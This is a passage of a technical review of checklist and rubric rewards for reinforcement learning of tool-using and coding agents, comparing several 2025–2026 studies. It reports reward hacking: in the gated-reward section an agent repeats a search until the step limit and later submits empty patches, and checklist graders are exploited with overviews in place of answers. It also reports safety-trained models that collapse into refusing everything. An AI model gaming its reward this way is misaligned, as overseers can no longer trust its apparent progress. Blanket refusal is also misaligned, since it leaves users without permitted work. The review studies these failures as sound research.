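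In the Vienna task, the potential $\Phi$ could be the checklist score so far. Booking the right flights would raise $\Phi$ by 0.3 and add 0.3 to the reward, and cancelling them would subtract 0.3 from both. At the end of the attempt, the agent would lose reward equal to the remaining score. Ng and colleagues tested a similar potential in a small grid world, where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

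In the basic version of GRPO, however, a potential that meets all the conditions has no effect. GRPO sums the reward over the whole rollout, and without discounting, the shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(x_0)$. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so this amount is the same for each and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gets a different result because it sets the potential to zero at the start and does not reset it to zero at the end. The shaping terms then add up to a bonus for the finished answer. The paper claims that the best policy is unchanged, but the 1999 theorem does not support this claim because its condition on final states is not met. The bonus is an ordinary additive reward, and whether it changes the best policy depends on its size relative to the reward for success.

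Potentials affect GRPO training only if they influence individual steps. *PGPO* (2026) does this for agents in multi-turn tasks. It estimates a state's potential from the rollouts that pass through that state, and uses the change in potential from one step to the next to adjust the advantage. The theorem inspired this method, but its classical form requires fixed potentials, and these estimates change as the policy changes.

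A developer also might not want the guarantee, because potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of rollouts. Shaping can help an agent learn to succeed sooner, but if the original reward is the success signal, rollouts A and B are equally good and remain so. A developer who wants the agent to ask before paying has to change the goal itself, with a sum or a product.

### Gates and sums in code

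Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to OpenEnv, shows how little code the choice between adding and multiplying requires. OpenEnv is a library for building training environments. It uses the word "rubric" for any piece of code that returns a score for an action and the observation that follows, so a test suite counts as one, and so does a call to an LLM grader. Three operators combine rubrics:

- `WeightedSum` adds scores with weights that must total 1.
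- `Gate` returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the score on unchanged.
- `Sequential` runs rubrics in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them returns 0, without running the rest.

With hypothetical rubrics for the Vienna task, the product looks like this:

```python
checklist = WeightedSum(
    [Flights(), Hotel(), AddedUp(), Report(), Consent()],
    weights=[0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2],
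)
reward = Sequential(Gate(TripBooked(), threshold=1.0), checklist)
```

The library has no operator for the bounded product, but a developer can build it from the same parts. After the gate, success is always 1, so a weighted sum of success and checklist gives $1-k+kc$:

```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(TripBooked(), threshold=1.0),
    WeightedSum([TripBooked(), checklist], weights=[0.8, 0.2]),
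)
```

Removing the first line inside `Sequential` turns this into an ordinary sum with $w=0.8$.

The effect of a gate depends on where it is placed. One example in the guide puts a compilation gate inside a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compilation, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. Code that does not compile loses the 0.2 and any reward from the tests, but it can still earn 0.3 for tidy formatting. In `Sequential`, the same gate would have reduced the whole reward to zero. `Gate` also differs from a multiplier of 0 or 1 when its input is a fraction. With a threshold of 0.5, a test score of 0.49 becomes 0 and a score of 0.5 stays 0.5, which is the kind of jump that Li and colleagues found harmful in chat training.

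`Sequential` has a practical advantage for agents, whose trajectories take a lot of compute to grade. If 80% of attempts fail the program's check, the LLM grader only has to grade the other 20%, whereas with a sum, it has to grade all of them.

In the guide's example of an LLM grader, the prompt asks for a mark from 0 to 10, but the code then clamps the mark to the range from 0 to 1. As described, this gives every mark from 1 to 10 full credit, so the criterion would hardly distinguish between attempts. Dividing the mark by ten before clamping would fix this.

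OpenEnv keeps the latest score of every component, and a training script can log each one separately. This is useful for a gated reward because the total can rise from 0.100 to 0.108 while the success rate falls from 20% to 12%, and only the separate curves would show the fall.

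## Training experiments in which a checklist replaces the success test

When no program can check whether a task succeeded, the checklist has to serve as the reward on its own. The six studies below trained models this way or close to it, and all six report gains. But gains can also come from reinforcement learning itself, from new training tasks, or from the knowledge of the larger model that wrote the criteria. Attributing a gain to the checklist requires a comparison run that is identical except that it has no checklist, and two of the four agent studies have no such run.

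### Two studies of single answers

The approach goes back to two papers from July 2025, neither of which concerns agents. Gunjal and colleagues, whose scoring formula appears in the first section, trained one policy on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 scientific ones. They trained both from Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

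For example, one medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The essential criteria include recommending about 150 mEq, the important ones include explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and the optional ones include interpreting the patient's base deficit.

Gunjal and colleagues tried both adding up the weights (explicit aggregation) and having the grader read the whole list and give a single mark from 1 to 10 (implicit aggregation). Implicit aggregation did better overall.

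The main baseline was the same grader giving a mark from 1 to 10 with no criteria. Training with the best rubric reward raised scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in relative terms. The gain was small when the baseline grader could also read a reference answer. This is the fairer comparison because the model that wrote the criteria had read one too.

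A smaller experiment separates the two influences. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One mark, no criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Criteria raised the score by 8 points without a reference answer and by 4 with one. Criteria written by physicians gave 34.8%. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the reference-guided score, but the difference between 32.0 and 31.7 is too small to support that claim.

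Spelling out the requirements before grading seems to help by itself, even when the criteria add no medical knowledge from a stronger model. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model of the policy's own size, wrote the criteria without a reference answer, the trained policy still scored 31.9%. Criteria written by GPT-4o-mini, which was also the grader, led to 32.7%. Most of the gain over the plain mark therefore remains when the model writing the criteria knows no more than the grader.

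There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, GPT-4o-mini graded the policies both during training and on HealthBench, itself a rubric benchmark, so a policy could score higher there by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem. Second, Gunjal and colleagues say that tool use and other agent tasks remain untested.

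The second paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), deals with chat instructions that contain several requirements. The researchers found that a model asked directly for a checklist tends to repeat the instruction, so they first had four small models write answers of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. They did this for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

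The items are yes-or-no questions, but the grader, the same 72B model, scores each one from 0 to 100. Viswanathan and colleagues sample 25 scores per item and take the mean to reduce noise. Language models are poor at some simple checks, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For those items, the model also writes a short program, and the program's result and the grader's score count equally in the average.

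This method trains the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. The policy writes two answers to each instruction, and the one with the higher weighted checklist score is treated as better. DPO then makes the better answer more likely relative to the other. Training uses only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item. The policy writes all the answers before training starts, so the checklist never scores anything the policy learns to write later.

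On InFoBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, training with the checklist raised the model's score from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same grader, nearly the same prompt and 25 samples, but no checklist, lowered the score from 78.1 to 76.1. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the checklist run also used the programs and could pick pairs by their largest difference on a single item, which is impossible with one overall score.

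The title overstates the results. Checklist training was the only method that improved all five benchmarks, but two specialized reward models reached 82.0 and 83.5 on InFoBench, and one of them beat the checklist by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. In early runs, the model sometimes gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist an item requiring a direct response. A later section covers this kind of exploitation.

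### CM2: a checklist for every turn

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies checklists to agents that talk with a user over several turns and call tools within each turn. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply, and the agent takes one or more steps in it.

The training data began as 310,000 synthetic tool-use dialogues, of which 30,000 passed the filters. The policy, an 8B base model, first learned to imitate 8,000 of these (supervised fine-tuning), then trained with reinforcement learning on another 8,000 longer and more complex dialogues. GPT-5 wrote a checklist for every turn of the reinforcement learning dialogues, for about $0.10 per dialogue.

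In one dialogue, the payment for a van comes to more than the user's $500 target, and the agent should suggest something cheaper instead of writing a caption with hashtags. The checklist item for this has the following fields:

- **Evidence:** a pointer to the passage in the original dialogue on which GPT-5 based the item.
- **Focus:** the part of the attempt to examine, here the reply. It can also be the reasoning, a tool call or a tool's output.
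- **Question:** whether the agent proposes cheaper options or adjustments instead of generating a caption.
- **Pass condition and failure examples:** the reply must offer at least one way to lower the cost, such as a longer term or a smaller vehicle. Writing the caption anyway is a failure.
- **Strictness:** whether the conversation has to stop if the item fails, here yes.
- **Dependencies:** items that must hold before this one can count, here a single item labelled D1.
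- **Weight:** here 0.2. The weights in a turn add up to 1.

The dependencies enter the reward as a product. Let $m_c(x)$ be 1 if criterion $c$ holds in state $x$ and 0 if not. When a step takes the agent from state $x$ to $x'$, criterion $c$ earns

$$r_c = \Big[\prod_{d \in D(c)} m_d(x)\Big]\,\big(1-m_c(x)\big)\,m_c(x')$$

where $D(c)$ is the set of prerequisites of $c$. The criterion earns credit at the step where it first becomes true, provided that every prerequisite was true before that step.

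The instructions given to GPT-5 require every prerequisite to concern a tool's output, so the rule helps against invented results. In the Vienna task, the item about reporting prices correctly could depend on the hotel search having returned prices. An agent that made up a price and searched afterwards would get nothing for that item, even if the price turned out to be right, because the item would already be true when the prerequisite was met and could no longer switch. The rule gates only that item, so the agent keeps any credit it earns on the rest of the checklist.

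The reward for the whole trajectory is the weighted credit, averaged over turns:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,r_{t,c}$$

where $L$ is the number of turns and $r_{t,c}$ is the credit that criterion $c$ earned in turn $t$. The user's messages come from the recorded dialogue and can't adapt to what the agent does. If a strict item fails, the next message may make no sense, so the rollout ends there. The formula leaves open what this costs the agent. Zhang and colleagues write $L$ as a property of the individual rollout. If it counts only the turns that the agent reached, a rollout that broke off in its first turn with 0.8 earns as much as one that averaged 0.8 over four turns. If it counts the turns of the recorded dialogue, the missing ones count as zeros.

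The dialogues involve more than 5,000 tools, none of which are implemented. When the agent repeats a recorded call exactly, the simulator returns the recorded output. For any other call, a language model generates an output that fits the examples in the dialogue. The same model also does the grading. It is lightweight, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. After every step, it checks each checklist item for the current turn in writing against the pass condition and each failure example, then answers true or false.

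Zhang and colleagues compared the result with further supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 dialogues. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ToolSandbox are, like τ²-Bench, tests of tool use:

| Benchmark | First fine-tuning | Further fine-tuning | CM2 | The grader model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
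| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

The policy outscored its own grader on every benchmark except τ²-Bench, so it did more than copy the grader's abilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker τ²-Bench result to the length of its conversations, which can exceed 30,000 tokens and run to 200 turns, whereas training stopped at 10,000 tokens and 30 turns. In a second experiment, they trained a stronger 8B reasoning model on 5,000 synthetic tasks modelled on τ²-Bench. On that benchmark, fine-tuning scored 32.8 and CM2 scored 41.4. In the telecom part, whose tools the training tasks did not cover, the scores were 23.7 and 37.0, so the gain did not come only from familiarity with particular tools.

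### What caused the gain in CM2?

Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with any other reward, such as a single mark from the 30B grader or a binary success reward. They criticize an earlier method, MUA-RL, for relying on binary outcomes in long interactions, but did not run it for comparison.

Supervised fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. Its second round slightly lowered scores on τ²-Bench and ToolSandbox and raised only the multi-turn BFCL score, so reinforcement learning with any reasonably informative reward might have beaten it. Both arms used the same dialogues, so better examples don't explain CM2's advantage. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of trial and error in a simulated environment, feedback from a 30B grader, GPT-5's judgment of what matters in each turn, and the checklist format.

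A checklist plausibly gives a less noisy reward than a mark out of ten. A grader that gives marks out of ten will score the same attempt slightly differently each time, so differences between rollouts can be mostly noise. A yes-or-no question with a stated pass condition leaves less room for this variation. Two further runs would test the argument, one using a single mark from the same grader and one giving a reward of 1 only if every strict item passes. There are no such runs, possibly because the final CM2 run took 64 GPUs and 680 hours.

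### Credit per trajectory, turn or step

Zhang and colleagues varied how they assigned checklist credit within a trajectory. The results above come from a version that uses a single advantage per rollout, as basic GRPO does. The turn-level version computes a separate advantage for each turn by comparing it with the same turn in the other rollouts.

The step-level version computes a baseline for each checklist item. If three of four rollouts eventually satisfy an item, its baseline is 0.75. A step that counts towards the item gets $1 - 0.75 = +0.25$ in a rollout that satisfies it and $-0.75$ in the one that does not. Many items need several steps, so the method also credits earlier steps at which the item was still open and its prerequisites were met, which Zhang and colleagues call backfilling. A step's advantage is the weighted average of these values over all the items open at that step.

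The checklist reward on held-out dialogues rose fastest at first with step-level credit, followed by turn-level credit. It then collapsed with both, earlier and more severely with step-level credit, but kept rising with trajectory-level credit. These results don't directly show how scores on the task benchmarks would have changed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise. Wrong verdicts partly average out over a whole trajectory, but with step-level credit each one directly affects the steps concerned. They add that normalization within the group can amplify the noise. However, their settings use 1 in place of the standard deviation that GRPO normally divides by, so division cannot have amplified the noise unless the granularity runs used other settings.

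Backfilling is another possible cause, because it reinforces detours that came before the item was satisfied. A step-level run without backfilling would have tested this. For the final model, Zhang and colleagues kept many criteria but assigned one reward per trajectory. A later section covers other attempts to reward single steps.

Groups of 48 rollouts reached a higher reward than groups of 24. Group size probably matters more for these agents than for single answers, because rollouts that fail a strict item end early and only part of a group reaches the later turns.

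### One forbidden action cancels the score

In CM2, a missing prerequisite costs the agent one item. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, which appeared a month earlier, used a harsher rule. Their rubric has three parts: subgoals, questions that the agent must put to the user, and forbidden behaviours. The reward is

$$R = g \cdot \frac{N + I}{2}$$

where $N$ is the share of subgoals completed, $I$ is the share of required questions asked, and $g$ is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. This is the plain product from the previous section, with an LLM grader deciding whether the gate opens.

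One task is to produce a family newsletter for an elderly person from a voice message. The agent may only use the transcription tool on recordings of up to 90 seconds, and transcribing without first confirming the length counts as a violation. The task has seven subgoals and five required questions. An agent that never asks how long the recording is, but does everything else right, misses one subgoal and one question. Without the gate, it would score $(6/7 + 4/5)/2 \approx 0.83$. The gate reduces this to zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing.

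Qwen3-235B generated 15,096 tasks of this kind, each with its own small set of tools. It then removed key details from the request and gave them to a simulated user, so the agent has to ask for them. A smaller model simulates the tools and keeps a list of earlier calls for each task, so two rollouts that make the same call get the same answer. The difference between their rewards then reflects what they did rather than random variation in the simulator's answers.

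After training on these tasks and about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.3 over the three parts of τ²-Bench, up from 18.8. On multi-turn BFCL, it rose from 28.1 to 42.6. Averaged over all seven subsets of the two benchmarks, it scored 42.9, compared with 36.0 for Qwen3-32B. The main baselines were Qwen3 models without further training and models trained with reinforcement learning on ToolStar, an open dataset of mathematics and search problems. The ToolStar models differed from the trained Qwen3-8B in both their training tasks and their reward.

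The ablations suggest that much of the gain came from the tasks. Training on the mathematics and search problems alone raised the τ² average to 28.8. Adding the tool tasks with every detail stated up front, so that the agent had nothing to ask, left it at 28.7. The average rose a further 15 points only when the requests withheld details. Removing the questions also removes one part of the rubric, so this comparison does not separate their effects. Still, the subgoals alone evidently helped little when the request stated every detail.

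Lyu and colleagues varied the data, the simulator and the number of demonstrations behind each rubric, but not the reward formula. They did not train with a single-score grader, without the gate, or with a fixed deduction for violations. The benchmark results also don't show whether the gate made forbidden behaviour less frequent, because they depend on whether the final state of the environment is correct.

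They did check the grader's consistency and found that repeated gradings of the same trajectories varied less as training progressed. Consistency is useful, but a grader can be consistently wrong, and with this formula one false alarm removes the agent's whole reward.

### Unfinished attempts and coarse rewards in safety training

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous tool calls while still completing ordinary tasks. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each task by filling in templates, such as "must call this tool" or "must not call that one". The criteria cover tool choice, tool arguments, the safety of the reply, and helpfulness. Programs check nearly all of them, and a language model judges only whether a reply is a refusal. The results therefore provide little evidence about LLM graders. Programs also make mistakes. For example,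 a pattern that forbids the word "password" in a tool's arguments would also flag a harmless search for advice on passwords.

The rubric score runs from −1, when the agent meets no criteria, to 1, when it meets all of them. An attempt that runs out of tokens before finishing gets −0.5 instead of a rubric score. Multiplying its score by zero would have been a mistake, because a finished attempt gets 0 for meeting half of its criteria by weight. A finished attempt that meets a quarter of them also gets −0.5, so a policy that does worse than that would get a higher reward by never finishing.

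The agent also loses 0.6 from its reward if its final response contains no reasoning, because a policy might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. With the deduction, a finished attempt has to meet 55% of its criteria to score the same as an unfinished one.

Unlike the two previous studies, Loye and colleagues ran other rewards through the same training algorithm. Their "rule" reward is 1 or 0. On a harmful request, the agent earns 1 by finishing with a refusal and calling no tools, and on a benign one by finishing after calling any tool at all. In another run, a safety model judged the whole attempt as safe or unsafe. In the table, risk is the average over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and utility is accuracy on ordinary function calls from BFCL:

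| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Utility | Qwen3-14B: risk | Utility | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Safety model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The rubric does clearly better on the 8B model and slightly better on the 14B model. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the coarse rewards gave lower risk only because the model could no longer make correct tool calls. Loye and colleagues repeated the failed runs with two more random seeds and got the same result. The mix of training tasks may have contributed to the failure. Of the 2,353 tasks, 2,000 are harmful requests, so a policy that refuses everything earns the full rule reward on 85% of the tasks.

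This is decent evidence that a detailed reward can beat a binary one in training agents, but it does not isolate the effect of the detail. The rubric run also had the deduction for missing reasoning, and GPT-5.1's criteria contain information about each task that the rule reward lacks.

In another baseline, relevant to the method of Viswanathan and colleagues, Loye and colleagues used the same rubric scores to choose the best and worst of 12 attempts and trained the 8B model on these pairs with DPO. Risk fell only to 37.6, and utility dropped to 60.7. A rubric that works well when it scores the policy's latest attempts can do much worse when it is used to choose fixed training pairs in advance.

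The names of the four groups of criteria do not predict how each group affects behaviour. When Loye and colleagues left out the criteria for safe tool arguments, the 8B model's risk fell from 15.9 to 9.7 and its utility fell from 79.5 to 75.7. When they left out the criteria for safe replies instead, risk rose to 27.9. They did not vary the penalty for unfinished attempts. All their training tasks are synthetic, with conversations of at most four turns.

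### An expert rubric for a search agent

The rubrics in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) started with human experts, while those described so far came from language models. The agent only rewrites a user's question, once. A fixed search engine then retrieves passages for the new wording, and a fixed model answers from them.

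Experts looked at about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, marked whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained why. Bansal and colleagues condensed the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent (weight 0.35), names the key entities (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is well formed (0.15). A grader scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The rubric is the same for every question, unlike those of Gunjal and colleagues.

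Bansal and colleagues keep the success test and add a rubric score to it, with a weight of 0.15 to 0.45. The test is a retrieval score that rises as more of the top passages contain the answer and as those passages rank higher. Two soft multiplicative gates lower the retrieval score if the rewritten question loses words from the original or is badly formed, but they always leave at least 20% of it.

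They trained Qwen3-1.7B with several rewards on Natural Questions, a public set of search queries. The second column gives the share of questions for which a passage with the answer is among the top three. The third gives the share of groups of eight rewrites in which the rewards differ, so that GRPO has something to learn from:

| Reward | Answer in top three | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
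| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Binary: answer found or not | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded score plus rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

Bansal and colleagues report a gain of up to 6% (meaning percentage points) over the binary reward, but the rewriter trained with the binary reward did worse than the original question. The gain over the original question is 2 points, and it falls to 0.6 when ten passages count instead of three.

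The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner because only the rubric differs. The rubric added about 2 points but hardly changed the share of groups with differing rewards, so the content of the criteria must have mattered, not just the finer scale. All three weights gave nearly the same result. Two other language models, which were not used in training and did not see the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher, 0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

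Easy questions, on which all eight rewrites succeed, probably account for most of the signal missing from the binary reward. Bansal and colleagues attribute the reward's failure to hard questions, on which all eight fail, but they report that this happened in only 18% of groups. If that figure describes the same kind of group as the 6.5% in the table, all eight succeeded in about 75% of groups. In that case, the graded rewards mainly added a ranking among successes.

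Bansal and colleagues tested their method on questions with known answers, although the paper's title describes a method for domains without verifiable answers and its example is financial services. They compute the retrieval score by searching the passages for those known answers. They report no run with the expert rubric alone, the only version a developer without known answers could use. They leave agents that act over several turns to future work.

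## Training experiments that combine a success signal with a process rubric

A software agent's success is easy to check. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code, reads and edits files over dozens of steps, and submits a patch that either passes or fails the project's test suite. A developer could train on that result alone, so a process rubric is worth using only if it improves the agent further. Measuring that improvement requires training the same starting model twice, once on the test results alone and once on the test results and the rubric. Two of the studies below did this, and the rubric added between two and six percentage points.

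Gains of that size are hard to interpret. Most of these studies report scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, so two points are ten tasks. For a model that solves 60% of them, the choice of tasks alone gives the score a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two models tested on the same tasks share part of that error, so the difference between their scores is somewhat more reliable than this figure suggests. Test results can also be wrong. *SWE-TRACE* notes that flaky tests can give different results from one run to the next, and that incomplete tests can accept a patch that does not resolve the issue.

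### Step rewards behind a threshold

An agent rewarded for its process may collect that reward and neglect the task. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *Agents' Last Exam*) produced this failure and then prevented it with a threshold. Their method, Gated Reward Accumulation, uses simple rules instead of an LLM grader to reward each step, so grading errors cannot explain the results.

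The outcome reward $O$ has four levels:

- −2 if the agent never submits
- −1 if it submits without having changed the code
- 0 if its patch fails the tests
- 10 if its patch passes

Each step can earn up to 0.4 more. The agent gets 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 if the tool call runs without an error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit tool (0.1 for a web search). A malformed action earns nothing. The method then works as follows:

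1. Let the agent run until it submits or reaches the step limit.
2. Determine $O$.
3. If $O$ is below a threshold $g$, which is 0 in the main experiment, discard all the step rewards.
4. Otherwise, add them to $O$.

With $p_t$ for the reward of step $t$, the total is

$$R = O + \mathbf{1}[O \ge g]\sum_t p_t$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. As printed in the paper, the formula also discards the step rewards when $O$ equals $g$, but the paper's account of the four thresholds it tested only fits the version above. A patch that fails the tests therefore still opens the gate. What the agent has to achieve is a submitted change to the code, not a solved task.

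Without the gate, an agent that never submits loses 2 points, but five good steps earn them back, assuming that the step rewards simply add up. Because submitting ends the attempt, an agent with more than five steps left gets a higher reward by taking good steps until the limit than by submitting a failing patch. With more than 30 steps left, continuing earns more than submitting even a correct patch.

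That is what happened in training. The total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the agent learned to repeat a text search until it ran out of steps. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified attempts that ended in a submission (the paper's completion rate), in a submission with changes to the code (its modification rate), and in a solved task:

| Training | Submitted | Submitted with changes | Solved |
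|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain addition, 25 updates | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Plain addition, 100 updates | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 25 updates | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 75 updates | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 updates | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The abstract reports 93.8% and 23.8% together, but they come from different checkpoints. On 50 tasks about Linux kernel crashes, 75 gated updates raised submissions from 22% to 86% and submissions with changes from 12% to 42%. The agent solved none of these tasks before or after the updates.

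The gate clearly prevented the collapse but did much less to improve the agent's work. The share of attempts that submitted an empty patch (the first column minus the second) rose from 28.0% before reinforcement learning to 71.4% after 75 gated updates. The agent had mostly learned that an empty submission loses 1 point and no submission loses 2. DeepSeek-V3, the larger model whose attempts served as demonstrations for fine-tuning, submitted in only 75.2% of its attempts but solved 16.4% of the tasks. The policy had 3 billion parameters and solved about one task in 500, so it almost never received the reward of 10.

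Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. With a threshold of −2, which every attempt reaches, the gate has no effect, and submissions fell to zero after 75 updates. With a threshold of 10, only solved tasks earn step rewards, so the formula becomes a bounded product, apart from the graded penalties for failure. Because the agent solved almost nothing, this setting amounted to training on the outcome alone. Submissions still increased, but more slowly than with a threshold of −1, which any submission reaches. The step rewards therefore seem to have been useful as long as the agent had to submit to collect them.

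*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a rubric-guided LLM reward raised patch completion on SWE-bench tasks by 17.5% over its baseline. A patch counts as completed if it is not empty and causes no execution error, so the gain is little evidence that more patches were correct. The paper measures completion because most of the models it tested rarely produced a correct patch. It reports each method's best result on the validation set during training, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

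### A sum that ranks every pass above every failure

*SWE-TRACE* uses a sum instead of a gate. The paper writes the reward as two cases, one for attempts that pass the tests and one for attempts that fail, but both reduce to

$$R = \gamma\,s + (1-\gamma)\,c, \qquad \tfrac12 < \gamma < 1$$

where $s$ is 1 if all tests pass and $c$ is a rubric score between 0 and 1. This is the plain sum from the second section, with enough weight on success that every pass outranks every failure. As with any such sum under GRPO, the weight has no effect in a group where every attempt fails. The paper gives the permitted range for $\gamma$ but not the value used.

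Each issue has its own rubric, which lists the files and functions the agent should need, the kind of change to make, and a reasonable number of steps. It also covers whether the agent located the fault, edited the code and checked the result in a sensible order, without repeating checks needlessly. A large model, MiniMax 2.5, wrote the first rubrics with access to each task's metadata, and a second model learned to write rubrics from these examples.

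A reward model then scores the finished trajectory against the rubric. It was trained on pairs of trajectories for the same issue. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the tests and the other did not. In others, both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 selected one for its process. The process score is therefore not independent of success, because the reward model has partly learned to predict which trajectories pass.

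Both versions of reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint:

| | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Solved after training on tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Solved after training on tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Tokens per issue, tests only | 29,800 | 30,600 |
| Tokens per issue, tests and rubric | 26,800 | 27,600 |

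The rubric added 2.7 points on the small model and 2.4 on the larger 30B model. Much of the small model's difference comes from the comparison run ending 1.6 points below its starting point. Training with the rubric gained only 1.1 points, or five to six tasks, over the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. The 30B result is more convincing because both runs improved, and the run with the rubric improved by more than twice as much.

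The lower token use is probably real and unsurprising, because the rubric includes a step budget. *SWE-TRACE* does not test the rubric with any item removed, so it does not show whether the gain came from naming the right files, rewarding orderly work or limiting the steps. Naming the files gives the policy information about the solution that the tests do not provide.

The same scorer was more useful after training. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, the scorer rates each against the rubric, and the agent executes only the highest-rated one. This raised the 30B model's score by 7.7 points, from 63.5% to 71.2%, but the 4B model's by only 1.8 points. Part of the 30B model's gain comes from using more computation, since running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing among them reached 69.9%. But the guided agent took about 37 minutes per issue, compared with 64 for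 the parallel attempts, and executed 128 actions in the environment instead of 392.

### Rewarding agents for checking their own work

A test suite shows whether the final patch works, but not whether the agent had good reason to think it does. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supplements the outcome reward with a score from a process rubric that focuses on how well the agent verified its work. An LLM grader reads the whole trajectory and judges whether the agent wrote a test that reproduces the reported bug, whether that test checks for the right behaviour, and whether the agent took failures seriously.

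With this rubric, an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified. An earlier Orchard agent, built on the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, had reached 64.3% after fine-tuning and 67.5% after reinforcement learning. The 2.2-point gain over that agent may not come from the rubric, because the change of base model could easily account for all of it. The project's best result, 73.0%, also depends partly on a different method, in which a small model trained on past attempts picks the most promising of several candidates.

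The Orchard project also developed two alternatives to a rubric, and they are a useful reminder that a rubric is only one way to get more out of each rollout. The first, Balanced Adaptive Rollout, keeps the plain success signal and changes how many attempts the agent makes:

1. Sample a small batch of attempts at a task and run the tests.
2. Try to put together a training group of fixed size in which the share of successes lies within a target range.
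3. If that is impossible, sample another batch and try again.
4. On reaching a maximum number of attempts, accept the best group available.

When all attempts at a task get the same result, Balanced Adaptive Rollout keeps sampling that task, while DAPO moves on to others. Sampling the same task again suits tasks the agent occasionally solves. With a success rate of 5%, 16 attempts include at least one success 56% of the time. If the agent never succeeds, more sampling can't produce a useful group, but a rubric can still rank the failures.

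The second alternative, on-policy distillation, rewards the policy for each token according to how well it matches a stronger teacher model. Peng and colleagues report that it does about as well as Balanced Adaptive Rollout with fewer rollouts. They also note that the signal is only as reliable as the teacher and does not reflect whether the agent checked its work, which is why they added the rubric.

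### Using the rubric to choose the training data

A rubric can also influence training without entering a reward at all. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use one while collecting attempts for fine-tuning. At every step, the agent proposes several actions and an LLM grader picks one. The grader gives each action 0 to 4 points on four criteria with equal weights:

- whether it follows a recommended workflow, which includes reproducing the bug and running tests
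- how much useful information it is likely to produce
- whether it builds on what the agent has already found out
- whether it avoids errors and pointless loops

The agent executes the chosen action and continues. The rubric shapes the attempt along the way, but the finished attempt joins the training set only if it passes the tests. In reward terms, this is a hard gate. Huang and colleagues criticize success-only training for wasting good work in attempts that narrowly fail, but their own method still discards those attempts.

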